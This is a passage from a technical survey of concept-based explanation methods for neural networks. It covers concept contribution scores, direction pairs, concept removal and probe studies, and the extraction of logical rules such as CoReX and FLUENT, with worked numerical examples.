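RCAV, a later variant, takes a step of noticeable size along the concept vector and compares the change in class probability with the changes from steps in random directions. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) used RCAV in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*.

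Neither method accounts for how much of the concept an image contains. For a photograph of a plain brown horse, the "zebra" score can be highly sensitive to the concept "striped", because adding stripes would raise it. But stripes did not contribute to the score the photograph actually got, since the horse has none.

### Weight times presence score

A contribution score combines sensitivity with presence. The simplest case is a concept bottleneck model whose last step is linear:

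class score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + b

Each c is a concept's presence score, each w is that concept's weight for the class, and b is an offset. A concept's contribution is its weight times its presence score. The numbers in this example for "macaw" are invented.

| Concept | Presence score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Colourful plumage | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
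| Webbed feet | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to 3.1, and adding the offset of −0.5 gives a class score of 2.6. The main advantage of this design is that the contributions and the offset account for the entire score.

The contributions still depend on what we compare the image with. In the table, "webbed feet" counts slightly against "macaw", although the bird almost certainly has none. Suppose the average presence scores over all photographs are 0.9 for "beak", 0.3 for "colourful plumage" and 0.4 for "webbed feet". Compared with the average photograph, the contributions are 0, 1.5 and 0.6. The missing webbed feet now support "macaw", and the beak contributes nothing because nearly every photograph has one.

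A third comparison is between the predicted class and the runner-up. If "beak" has a weight of 1.5 for the runner-up, "toucan", it adds 1.35 to that class's score and 0.9 to the score for "macaw", so it reduces the macaw's lead by 0.45. All three figures for the beak (0.9, 0 and −0.45) are correct, so an explanation has to state which comparison it uses.

The calculation also assumes that each score measures only the concept it is named after. If leakage has put other information about the species into the "beak" score, the contribution of 0.9 is still exact for that score, but part of it comes from the leaked information rather than the beak.

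Both factors are necessary. The percentages from Language-Anchored Decomposition, for example, omit the class weights, so they describe the activations and not the decision.

### One direction to read a concept and another to write it

For an ordinary network, Zhou and colleagues split the class score into concept contributions using one vector per concept. Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that each concept needs two. The decoding direction measures how much of the concept a patch contains, and the network adds the concept to its representation along the encoding direction.

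The two differ whenever the activations also contain something unrelated to the concept. Suppose the activations of a patch are

x = αs + βd

where s is the encoding direction, α the amount of the concept, d the direction of something unrelated, such as brightness, and β its amount. Let s be (1, 0) and d be (1, 1). A patch with α = 2 and β = 3 then has activations (5, 3). Reading along s gives 5, which includes the brightness. The decoding direction w = (1, −1) cancels the brightness and gives the correct amount, 5 − 3 = 2.

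Now suppose the class score is the second activation. Adding more of the concept changes only the first activation, so the concept has no influence on this class. But a step along w lowers the second activation, so TCAV would wrongly count the concept against the class in every image. A linear detector is trained to detect a concept, so its weights can be misleading when used to test the concept's influence. For this reason, Doumanoglou and colleagues run RCAV with encoding directions, as earlier researchers had suggested.

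Unlike the detectors trained on labels, this method discovers its concepts first, and they get their names afterwards. It sorts unlabelled patches into groups with linear detectors and favours solutions in which each patch belongs to few groups. The detectors' weights are the decoding directions. Each encoding direction comes from the way activations vary with the reading z:

s = cov(x, z) / var(z)

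The method calculates a concept's contribution only from patches in which the detector finds that concept. If it used all patches, the estimate for "car" would also include the effect of missing trees, because patches with more "car" tend to have less "tree".

Training also uses the network's predictions to find directions for which the predicted class is as uncertain as possible when every concept detector is exactly at its decision threshold. This steers the search towards concepts that affect the output. Finally, the researchers name each detector by comparing its maps with labelled masks, as in Network Dissection.

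With both directions, the class score splits by concept and by patch:

contribution of a concept in a patch = (class vector · s) × (reading in the patch − reading in the baseline)

A concept's contribution at each patch of the image is the product of two factors. The first shows how the concept affects the class score and is the same for every image. The second shows how much of the concept the patch contains, measured relative to a baseline. The baseline is an artificial set of activations at which no detector indicates whether its concept is present or absent. Suppose the first factor is 0.5 and four patches have readings of 4, 2, 0 and −2 relative to the baseline. Their contributions are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and since the network averages over patches, the concept adds 0.5 to the class score. Showing the patch contributions over the image gives a concept contribution map.

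The concepts' contributions, a correction for imperfect training and an unexplained residual add up to the difference between the image's class score and the baseline's. Splitting the difference this way requires a network that averages its last activations before a linear classifier, and it assumes that the network represents each concept as a direction.

On an artificial dataset with three known concepts, the method recovered the true directions almost perfectly. The true directions in real networks are unknown, so Doumanoglou and colleagues altered images to raise a detector's reading and recorded which way the activations moved. In two networks, about 90% of the encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement.

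Concepts that are easy to name do not necessarily affect the decision most. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, average sensitivity was 0.61 or 0.63 for 512 learned concepts, depending on the version of the method, and 0.69 for the network's individual units. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, matched named concepts worst but had the highest average sensitivity, 0.74. The researchers suggest that a clear concept affects a few classes, while a direction that mixes concepts affects many. The order was reversed in VGG16, so this is not a general rule.

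### The concepts of a deepfake detector

*Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, July 2026) applies direction pairs to a network that classifies faces as real or fake. It extracts 16 concepts from one of the network's later layers and names each one based on its five strongest examples, its overlap with parts of the face and its influence on the output.

The table shows seven of these concepts. "DeepFakes" is one of the four manipulation methods in the dataset. The last column gives the RCAV sensitivity of the "real" output, on a scale from −1 to 1.

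| Concept | Present in real faces | Present in DeepFakes | Sensitivity of "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100% | 100% | −0.13 |
| Real skin | 100% | 100% | 0.73 |
| Real nose and mouth | 89.5% | 2.8% | 0.99 |
| Real mouth | 89.4% | 6.7% | 0.09 |
| Fake mouth | 13.0% | 81.7% | −0.38 |
| Fake nose | 1.1% | 91.4% | −0.32 |
| Unnamed | 0% | 0% | 0.98 |

"Background" appears in every image and has almost no influence. The network also hardly responds to "real mouth", even though that concept separates real faces from DeepFakes nearly as well as "real nose and mouth" does. Looking only at where "real mouth" occurs would therefore overstate its influence. The output is extremely sensitive to the unnamed concept, but its detector never found it in the dataset, so its presence contributed to no decision there.

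Some of the concept names are doubtful. "Fake forehead" is present in 99.9% of real faces, overlaps mostly with hair, and has negligible influence on the output. The presence of the concepts also does little to distinguish real faces from fakes made with NeuralTextures, another method in the dataset. "Fake nose", for example, appears in only 3.1% of these fakes. The network either misses many of them or recognises them by something else, such as how strongly a concept appears.

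To test whether the concepts drive the output, Vanian and colleagues removed the concept readings from one image's activations and inserted those of another. The model's prediction then matched its prediction for the second image in 87.34% of cases. If the images were paired at random, about 66% of pairs would share a class, because 78.4% of the test images are fake. Predictions for those pairs would mostly match even if the transfer did nothing, so 66% is a rough baseline, and the result is clearly above it.

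The researchers also corrected the model's answers for 99.8% of misclassified images by adding or removing concepts. This is strong evidence that the directions can control the output, but the researchers chose the changes to flip the answer. Neither test depends on the concepts' names, so the results would be the same if "fake forehead" were called "hair".

### Heatmaps for one concept

Contribution maps of this kind only work near the end of a network, where the remaining computation is linear. Another approach restricts an ordinary heatmap method to one concept. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) does this with layer-wise relevance propagation.

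Relevance propagation starts from an output score and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

relevance passed from j to i = (contribution of i to j / all contributions to j) × relevance of j

If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same at each layer down to the pixels.

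Motzkus and colleagues pause relevance propagation at the layer where they trained a concept vector, keep only the part of the relevance that points along the vector, and then resume. If the model detects a cat and the concept is "eye", the resulting map should show the pixels that supported "cat" through "eye". This step doesn't preserve the total relevance, so the map doesn't show what share of the score the concept accounts for. The method also assumes that the vector represents only the concept.

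One study compared three kinds of vector in two object detectors. Net2Vec vectors, which are trained on masks, gave the best-placed maps for most concepts. PatCAV vectors, which estimate the encoding direction from covariance, gave more scattered maps that included other parts of the object and the background, although they were best for "plant".

Motzkus and colleagues then removed pixels in order of their importance on each map. All the maps did much better than a random order, and PatCAV was particularly good at lowering the detected object's score. The researchers think this is because its maps include more context. Removing the most important pixels for a cat will lower the "cat" score whether or not they relate to eyes. A map that is less specific to its concept can therefore do better on this test.

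The most useful finding is that maps for "surfboard", "skis" and "stop sign" showed these objects supporting the label "person" in several photographs. People often appear with these objects in COCO, the dataset used to train the models. The maps are a good reason to suspect that the models use the objects to detect people, and removing the surfboard from the picture would test this.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a removal into the heatmap. GPT-4o proposes phrases for each class, and the segmentation model GroundedSAM finds them in images. The method keeps phrases that occur often enough and whose masks cover enough of the object, which leaves 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. Each concept's vector is the average activation for segments showing that concept minus the average for segments showing other concepts.

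For each concept, ConEx makes a map of where it appears and multiplies it, cell by cell, by the relevance for the class in the channels associated with the concept. A cell is bright only if both are high. It then sets the region where the concept map is above its own average to zero and calculates a weight:

weight = (class probability before − class probability after) / class probability before

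If hiding the "yellow beak" of a hornbill lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.20, the weight is 0.75. If hiding "black feathers" lowers it to 0.72, the weight is 0.10. The final heatmap is the weighted sum of the concepts' maps.

Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx with eight heatmap methods by removing pixels in order of importance. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average class probability during removal was 8.49% for ConEx and 9.53% for the best alternative (lower is better). The difference is small, and ConEx has an advantage in this test because its weights already come from hiding parts of the same image. Its lead is more convincing on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds for which researchers can measure each part's importance by changing it. ConEx scored 0.64 there for highlighting only the important parts, compared with 0.61 for the next best method.

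The weights also have weaknesses. Concepts with overlapping regions get credit for the same pixels, and concepts with larger regions tend to get larger weights. The phrase filter also favours concepts on the object itself, so ConEx might never test "surfboard" as a reason for "person". The position maps work only for convolutional networks, and Elisha and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

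### Removing the concept from the input or the activations

Removing a concept from the image, as OCCAM and ConEx do, gives the most direct evidence of its contribution because it measures the model's actual output instead of calculating what the output should be. The edit certainly causes the change in output, but it may do more than remove the concept. Painting over a yellow beak also removes a patch of yellow and a curved outline, and zeroing a region adds a dark shape.

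One can instead remove the concept from the activations. Wang and colleagues describe how Elazar and colleagues did this for language models: they trained a linear detector, deleted the direction it used, and measured how much worse the model performed. For a concept vector v of length 1, the deletion is

new a = a − (a · v)v

With a = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the reading a · v is 2. Subtracting 2v from a gives the new activations (0.8, −0.6). Their reading is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so this detector can no longer find the concept.

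Deleting v isolates this concept's contribution only if v carries no other concept. Fong and Vedaldi's vectors for "dog" and "cat" had a cosine similarity of 0.81. If a patch's activations point exactly along "cat", deleting "dog" lowers the "cat" reading by 0.81², or 66%. A drop in the "pet" score would then be weak evidence that the "dog" concept in particular mattered. Comparing that drop with the drops from deleting a random direction and the direction of a related concept would show how much of the effect is specific to "dog". The concept may also survive in other directions, which one can check by training a new detector for it on the edited activations.

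A reading of zero can be unusual for the network, so Doumanoglou and colleagues replace the reading with a typical value from patches without the concept. They do this by shifting the activations along the encoding direction, so that other concepts change as little as possible.

As in the tests of detected positions, removing a concept may not show that the model uses it if other evidence is enough to keep the score the same. Suppose a class score equals the higher of the presence scores for "beak" and "plumage", both 0.9. Removing either concept leaves the class score at 0.9, but removing both lowers it to zero. Removing concepts in pairs shows that the model uses both, but 30 concepts make 435 pairs to test.

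### Toxicity and the next word in Gemma-2-2B

In August 2026, Palit, Draye and colleagues used removal to compare what a concept detector depends on with what the model's output depends on. Their paper, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, studies Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. For toxicity, they paired toxic sentences with polite rewrites and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the detector's direction. The detector classified 90.0% of new sentences correctly.

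The researchers then replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, a model that imitates the layer's computation using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, this let them trace both the toxicity score and the model's choice of next token back to the features that produced them. They grouped the features by whether they contributed only to the detector, only to the output, or to both. The table shows the concept score after removing each group, and how often the most likely next token changed.

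| Concept | Score before | Detector's features removed | Output's features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0% of tokens changed) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Removing about 190 features that only the toxicity detector relied on cut the toxicity score by 60% without changing any output tokens. Removing about 350 features that only the output relied on changed every token but barely changed the toxicity score. A fourth concept, whether a question needs several steps of reasoning, followed a similar pattern, although its detector gave every test prompt a negative score.

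This shows that a detector can respond to computations that don't affect the output under test. The last column doesn't support Palit and colleagues' further conclusion that representing a concept and producing output use separate circuits. About 166 features served both purposes, and removing them lowered the toxicity score more than removing the detector's own features did and also changed 38% of the tokens.

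The separation also partly results from how they formed the sets. The first set excludes every feature that the tracing linked to the next token, so removing it should leave that token unchanged. The experiment confirms that the tracing found the right features, but it doesn't test removing the same number of random features, which would show how easily the next token changes in general.

The result for truthfulness is weaker. Removing the detector's own features lowered the score by only 29% and changed a quarter of the tokens, while removing the shared features nearly eliminated the score and changed two thirds of the tokens. Judging whether a statement is true apparently overlaps more with predicting how it continues. The detector may also respond to something narrower than truthfulness. One of its most informative features responds to place names, and the training data included many statements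 about the locations of cities.

The main toxicity result also held in a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, though removing the shared features raised the toxicity score instead of lowering it. The Llama model's truthfulness detector was right only 55.2% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the lack of any effect on the truthfulness score means little.

The choice of output limits what these measurements can show about decisions. In an example from Palit and colleagues, the prompt is a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and then mentions the platform, and the model continues with "removed". The model may choose that word because of the grammar and the topic, regardless of what its features represent about the quotation. If the prompt asked whether the message was toxic, those same features might well determine the answer.

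Counting changed tokens is also a coarse measure. If the probability of "removed" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and no other token exceeds it, the token is not counted as changed. The count also leaves out effects on later words, such as a refusal two sentences later. To explain a content filter's decision, one would have to repeat the removal with the filter's own score as the output, and report how much the score changed and whether the decision flipped.

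## Writing the explanation as a logical rule

A contribution score assigns one number to each concept, so the explanation is still a list. Some reasons don't fit into a list. A tower and a bungalow both have windows, but highlighting them doesn't show that they are one above another in the tower and side by side in the bungalow. Rabold and colleagues give this and several other examples of what highlighting leaves out.

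| What matters | What a highlight shows | What a rule can add |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The windows of a building | The windows are above each other |
| Absence | A flower in someone's hand | The person holds no weapon |
| Amount | The air holes in a wheel rim | Every hole is smaller than 0.5 mm |
| State | An eye | The lids are tightened, a sign of pain, and not wide open, a sign of being startled |

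Contribution scores can count a concept's absence as evidence for a class, as with the macaw's missing webbed feet, but one number per concept can't express a relation between two concepts. A list of highlighted concepts also doesn't show whether the class requires all of them or any one would be enough.

### From detections to facts

A logical rule works on facts, which are statements that are either true or false. For a photograph called face7, concept detectors might supply these:

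contains(face7, a), isa(a, nose)

contains(face7, b), isa(b, mouth)

top_of(a, b)

In words, the photograph contains a nose and a mouth, and the nose is above the mouth. Turning detections into facts discards the detectors' confidence, since presence scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "present". Rule-learning programs also usually treat anything the facts don't state as false, so if a detector misses the mouth, the program treats the face as having no mouth.

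How much such errors matter depends on the rule. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) tests this on artificial scenes, with a model that got only 78.7% of the objects' colours right. The rule learner Popper still found perfect rules for whether a scene contains a large red sphere, for two objects joined by "and", and for two joined by "or". It failed on "exactly two metal objects" and "all spheres are blue", which the paper attributes to Popper's strict logic. Such rules are also fragile, because one wrong detection can change a count or make an "all" statement false. The right answers came from the scenes' true labels, so the experiment tests learning rules from noisy facts rather than explaining a network.

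### The rearranged faces

Rabold and colleagues wanted to explain networks whose decisions depend on relations between parts, so they built a dataset in which only those relations should matter. They covered the features of real faces with a skin-like texture, then pasted in eyes, a nose and a mouth cut from other photographs. The parts are in their natural places in half of the test images and mixed up in the rest. Both halves contain pasted parts, so traces of the pasting don't reveal the class.

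They trained AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 to tell the two kinds of image apart, using 18,002 images. Each network was more than 99% accurate on 1,998 test images. The explanation then took four steps:

1. Detectors trained on the network's activations produce a mask for eyes, one for the nose and one for the mouth.
2. The method keeps the largest connected region of the nose and mouth masks, and the two largest for the eyes. The point midway between a region's outer edges becomes the part's position.
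3. It compares the positions. One part is "above" another if it is higher and the horizontal distance is no more than about twice the vertical distance. "Left of" works the same way. "Below" and "right of" would only repeat this information, so the method omits them.
4. Aleph, a program for inductive logic programming (learning logical rules from examples), receives the facts for 100 images and learns a rule.

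The 100 images consisted of 50 from each predicted class, chosen because their network scores were closest to the boundary between the classes. Aleph picks one positive example and writes the most specific rule that fits it, which lists everything known about that image. It then searches for a shorter version that fits many positive examples and few negative ones, sets aside the examples this rule covers, and repeats the process with the rest.

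Suppose the eyes are at (70, 90) and (130, 90), the nose is at (100, 130), and the mouth is at (100, 170), where the second number is the distance in pixels from the top. The left eye is 30 pixels to the left of the nose and 40 pixels higher, so it is both "above" and "left of" the nose. It is 30 pixels to the left of the mouth but 80 pixels higher, so it is "above" the mouth but not "left of" it.

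Aleph learned the same rule for VGG16 and ResNeXt-50. An image is a face if it contains a nose and a mouth, the nose is above the mouth, and some other part is above the nose. The rule does not name this third part, which can only be an eye.

This short rule is enough because the dataset has few arrangements. If the eyes are interchangeable, two eyes, a nose and a mouth can fill the four places in 12 ways, only one of which is correct. "The nose is above the mouth" is true of five of the 12. In four of these, the nose is in an eye's place with nothing above it, so the second condition leaves only the correct face.

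AlexNet has a different rule, which requires a part above the nose, above the mouth and to the left of the nose, but doesn't require the nose to be above the mouth. With the positions given earlier, this rule also selects only the correct face, because when the nose and mouth swap places, the left eye is too far above the nose to count as "left of" it.

The rules matched the networks' decisions on 99.60% of the test images for VGG16, 99.05% for AlexNet and 99.75% for ResNeXt-50. The 1,998 test images include the 100 that Aleph learned from, but these are too few to change the result much.

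The detectors' masks were much less accurate, with a set IoU between 0.228 and 0.350. A low IoU matters less for a rule about relations than for an outline shown to a reader. If a nose measures 20 by 20 pixels and its mask is 40 by 40 pixels around the same centre, the IoU is only 0.25 but the position is exactly right. If the nose and mouth are 40 pixels apart, both positions can also be wrong by almost 20 pixels before their order changes.

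### What agreement with the network shows

Agreement of 99% is weak evidence that the rule describes how the network decides, because the networks were themselves more than 99% accurate. A rule that always gives the true label agrees with a network exactly as often as the network is right, so any such rule would reach 99% here. Someone who had never seen the networks could have written "the nose is above the mouth and an eye is above the nose" and got the same score.

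Correcting for chance agreement doesn't help. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With two equally common classes, 99.05% agreement still gives a kappa of 0.98. Kappa removes the agreement expected from guessing, but not the agreement that occurs because the rule and the network are both right.

A network could also classify the images in this dataset without comparing the positions of the parts. Rabold and colleagues pasted the parts at the original positions of the facial features, so the network could just check whether there is a nose in the middle of the face and a mouth near the bottom. It would make the same decisions as the learned rule on every image. Moving the whole face within the frame would help distinguish the two explanations, because it changes the parts' absolute positions but not their positions relative to each other.

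*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, where the rules give the same outputs as the model, from internal fidelity, where the rules reach those outputs in the same way as the model. External fidelity doesn't guarantee internal fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can match all of a model's outputs and still be misleading about which features the model uses.

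Their example is a classifier for bail decisions that uses race and gender. They constructed rules that imitate it but mention only acceptable features, such as previous jail time and missed court dates. This works when the acceptable features contain enough information to reconstruct the forbidden ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same problem in explanation models generally, which often depend on different variables from the original model because variables are often correlated. The paper regards these explanation models as summary statistics of the predictions.

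Rules that explain a model can be compared with rules learned without it. In *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024) train one set of rules on a model's outputs and another on the true labels, then check which set agrees with the model more. If both agree equally well, the model's outputs added nothing that the labels didn't already contain. They also compare which features are most important in the rules and in the model, and propose a method that gives the model's ranking of features to the rule learner. They test on tabular data, where the features are already named columns. With images, errors by the concept detectors would be another source of disagreement.

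Another option is to measure agreement only on the images that the network gets wrong. A rule that always gives the correct label would agree with the network on none of these images, so a rule that reproduces most of the network's mistakes must have captured something about the network. But in the face experiment, each network made fewer than 20 mistakes on the test images, so this measure would have been imprecise.

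### CoReX

Rabold and colleagues chose their three concepts in advance, but other methods take the concepts from the network. *ERIC* (2020) treats each filter of a convolutional network as one concept, reduces its output to on or off, and extracts rules that relate the filters to each other. This assumes that a filter stands for a single concept, which is often false. For example, the AlexNet filter responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

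*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) presents CoReX, which makes a similar assumption but chooses the filters by their effect on the decision. CoReX uses the method of Achtibat and colleagues to trace the class score back through each filter of the last convolutional layer. Filters with enough relevance become concepts, and the image region where a filter's relevance lies becomes a polygon. CoReX then computes relations between the polygons, including direction, distance, and whether one overlaps or contains the other, and Aleph learns rules from these facts.

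Each fact also records whether the concept counted for or against the class. For example, a rule for choosing "teapot" over "vase" could require a spout to the right of a handle, with both counting for "teapot". This rule covers only teapots that point to the right, so a class usually needs several rules.

The rules identify each concept by a filter number until people look at example images and name the filter. In one experiment, the rule for cancerous tissue that covered the most positive images (213 of 250) was that concept 1097 is to the bottom right of concept 247. A pathologist could not use this rule without names for both filters.

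Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on the rearranged faces, on photographs of women and men, on teapots and vases, and on microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue. They also tested whether the network depends on the concepts in the rules. They first switched off only the filters with too little relevance to appear in the facts, then also switched off the filters named in the rules. The table shows the network's F1 score in both cases for five of the ten experiments.

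| Images | Rules agree with network | F1, irrelevant filters off | F1, rule filters off too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged faces (training) | 98.6% | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Rearranged faces (test) | 99.8% | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women against men (test) | 99.8% | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots against vases (training) | 99.7% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cancerous tissue (test) | 99.8% | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The agreement figures are even weaker evidence than those of Rabold and colleagues, because they apparently come from the same images that Aleph used to learn the rules. Aleph tries to cover every positive example and stores any that fit no general rule as separate entries, so near-perfect agreement is expected. For the rearranged faces, the best rule covered only 44 of 257 positive training images, whereas one rule about labelled noses and mouths had been enough for Rabold and colleagues. Agreement on these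 faces fell to 85–89% when Popper was used instead of Aleph.

Switching filters off is a better test because it changes the network. On the rearranged faces, the network clearly depends on the filters in the rules. The F1 of 0.669 on the test images is about what a classifier would get by calling every image a face. For teapots and tissue, switching off the rule filters made almost no difference, so the network did not need any of the concepts that the rules name. Finzel and colleagues conclude that the results strongly support their hypothesis, but only the rearranged faces show a large drop in performance.

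Even there, the cause is uncertain, because the training experiment removed 44 of 348 relevant filters and removing 44 others might have done similar damage. The test also provides little evidence about the relations. Switching off a "nose" filter removes the nose and every "above" or "below" relation that involves it, so the F1 score would fall whether or not the network compares positions.

In one example from Finzel and colleagues, a rule for "female" relied on an artefact at the border of one photograph. They prohibited that concept and had Aleph learn the rules again. The new rules matched the network as well as before on everything except that photograph. Agreement with the network's decisions therefore can't show which set of rules, if either, the network follows.

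CoReX is more useful for finding unusual cases. The rules did not cover one teapot that the network recognised. The best rule failed because the spout was not among the concepts that mattered most for that image. A man whom the network had classified as a woman matched none of the rules for "female". In both cases, the missing facts suggest that the image is worth inspecting.

Finzel and colleagues also asked four bird experts to rank explanations by usefulness for two pairs of similar bird groups. The experts preferred heatmaps combined with rules in words, along with official species descriptions, to heatmaps or rules alone. Their rankings agreed moderately for sparrows (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but barely for blackbirds (0.18). An explanation can also help people tell birds apart without accurately describing how the network does it.

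### FLUENT

If the rules come from experts instead of the network's outputs, readers get the criteria that people in the field already use. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, presented such a system, called FLUENT. Experts write one or more rules for each class, and FLUENT picks the rule that best fits the image. For their bee photographs, the rules are:

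- Bumble bee: fuzzy body, and no dense hair on the hind legs.
- Hairy leg bee: fuzzy body, and dense hair on the hind legs.
- Green metallic sweat bee: green head and thorax, pollen on the hind legs, no fuzzy body, and no dense hair on the hind legs.

Concepts can also come from a model instead of experts. In *Concept-RuleNet* (2025), a vision-language model extracts concepts from training images. The system combines these concepts into rules, then checks whether each concept is present in a new image.

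FLUENT trains a linear detector for each concept on the features of an existing network, and a classifier for the labels on the same features. It allows for errors by both. On labelled images, it counts how often each detector reports a concept as present when it is present and when it is absent, and does the same for the classifier's labels. For a new image, every rule gets a score:

score = P(classifier's label | rule's class) × sum over the concept states that satisfy the rule of the product of P(detector's output | state) × P(state)

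The first factor is the probability that the classifier would give this label if the rule's class were correct. The sum covers every combination of present and absent concepts that makes the rule true. For a rule such as "c₁ or c₂", the three combinations are c₁ alone, c₂ alone, and both. P(state) is the prior, the share of images in which the concept has the given state, present or absent. Dividing a rule's score by the total for all rules gives its confidence.

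In the simplest case, class A has the rule "c", class B has the rule "not c", and the prior is 0.5. The classifier predicts A, which it does with probability 0.9 if the true class is A and 0.2 if it is B. The detector outputs "absent" for c, which it does with probability 0.3 if c is present and 0.9 if it is absent.

| | Rule A: c | Rule B: not c |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier says A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Detector says absent | 0.3 | 0.9 |
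| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.135 | 0.09 |
| Confidence | 0.6 | 0.4 |

FLUENT selects rule A, which lists c as present although the detector marked it absent, because the classifier's label outweighed the detector's output. This is reasonable if the aim is to guess what the image contains, but it means that the stated reason partly follows from the decision it is supposed to explain. With a less reliable classifier, whose two probabilities were 0.7 and 0.4, rule B would score 0.18 and rule A 0.105, so the explanation would be for a class that the classifier did not choose.

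To show readers what the concepts look like, FLUENT highlights each one that the rule mentions. For a concept that should be present, it uses occlusion to find the patch whose removal gives the lowest presence score, and highlights that patch. Some patch always gives the lowest score, so FLUENT would highlight one for c even in the example above. Mirhaji and colleagues note that a highlight doesn't guarantee that the concept is present.

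An absent concept can't be highlighted in the input image, so FLUENT highlights it in the most similar image that contains it, which it finds by comparing the network's features. For example, someone who reads that a sweat bee has no dense hair on its hind legs can see a bee that does. The highlighted hair shows what the concept looks like and is not evidence about the classifier.

### Results on patterns and bees

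Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT with 12 existing networks on two datasets. The first contains artificial images with 16 invented patterns and three classes. Each class has two rules, and each rule involves eight patterns. The second contains photographs of bees from the three groups above, with one rule per group. For six of the networks, the table gives the percentage of test images for which the classifier's label, the selected rule and the rule's class were correct.

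| Network | Patterns: classifier | Patterns: rule | Patterns: rule's class | Bees: classifier | Bees: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (TV) | 39.0 | 69.7 | 85.3 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 40.3 | 47.7 | 67.3 | 84.7 | 62.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.3 | 93.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 85.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L (FCMAE only) | 94.7 | 54.0 | 94.0 | 63.3 | 43.8 |
| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 99.7 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 97.7 | 84.3 |
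| Swin-B (IN-22k) | 99.0 | 94.7 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 98.2 |

On the artificial images, choosing the right rule requires accurate concept detectors. The ConvNeXt version pretrained only with FCMAE, which trains a model to fill in hidden parts of images, had an accurate classifier, but its detectors were right 56.9% of the time, and it found the right rule for 54.0% of images. Knowing the class narrows the choice to two rules, so this is little better than guessing.

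For ResNet-50, the rules identified the class 85.3% of the time, compared with 39.0% for the classifier. That accuracy would be useful in a system meant to correct labels, but the rules fail as explanations because the selected rule belonged to a different class from the classifier's label for 66.7% of images, and a rule for one class can't explain why a classifier chose another. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the rule interprets the predicted evidence and does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning.

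On the bee photographs, the rules were right less often than the classifier for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. ConvNeXt V2-L labelled 99.7% of the photographs correctly, but the selected rule was right for 85.8%, with an average confidence of 0.967. Since each group has one rule, a program that ignored the concepts and printed the rule for the classifier's label would have scored higher than FLUENT for every network.

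Mirhaji and colleagues suggest that the detectors, which were tested on selected examples, may do worse on field photographs, where a leg can be hidden and a bee may carry no visible pollen. The scoring formula could add to the problem because it uses only the detectors for concepts that a rule mentions, which can favour short rules.

Suppose a photograph shows a green sweat bee without visible pollen. The detectors correctly report a green head, no fuzzy body and no dense leg hair, but also report no pollen. Assume that every detector is right 95% of the time and that the classifier, which labels the photograph "sweat bee", is right 80% of the time and divides its errors equally. The priors are about two thirds for a fuzzy body and one third for each of the other concepts, as in the bee data. The bumble bee rule has the highest confidence, 0.70. It uses only two concepts, so the green head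 doesn't lower its confidence, while the missing pollen greatly lowers the confidence of the sweat bee rule. If the formula used all four detectors for every rule, the sweat bee rule would have the highest confidence, 0.63. Mirhaji and colleagues derive this fuller formula but do not use it in their experiments.

The bee results are also not fully independent, because all 600 test photographs were among the 8,125 used to calculate the classifier's error rates. As with the CUB birds, each photograph's concept labels are copied from its group, so every sweat bee counts as carrying pollen even if the photograph shows none. A system that correctly reported "no pollen" and rejected the sweat bee rule for that reason would lose a point.

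## Testing explanations with people

Mirhaji and colleagues did not test FLUENT on users, so nobody knows whether a bee researcher would notice when the system selects the wrong rule. User studies of explanations usually measure one or more of four things.

| Aim | What participants do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the main model | Read the explanation and say what the model will answer | People who know the right answer can predict an accurate model without the explanation |
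| Noticing errors | Say whether the model's answer is right | The study needs enough cases in which the model is wrong |
| Making better decisions | Decide for themselves, with and without the explanation | The model's answer may help more than the explanation does |
| Trust | Rate how much they trust the model | A high rating is harmful when the model is wrong |

Ramaswamy and colleagues, who recommended at most 32 concepts, had people predict a model's output.

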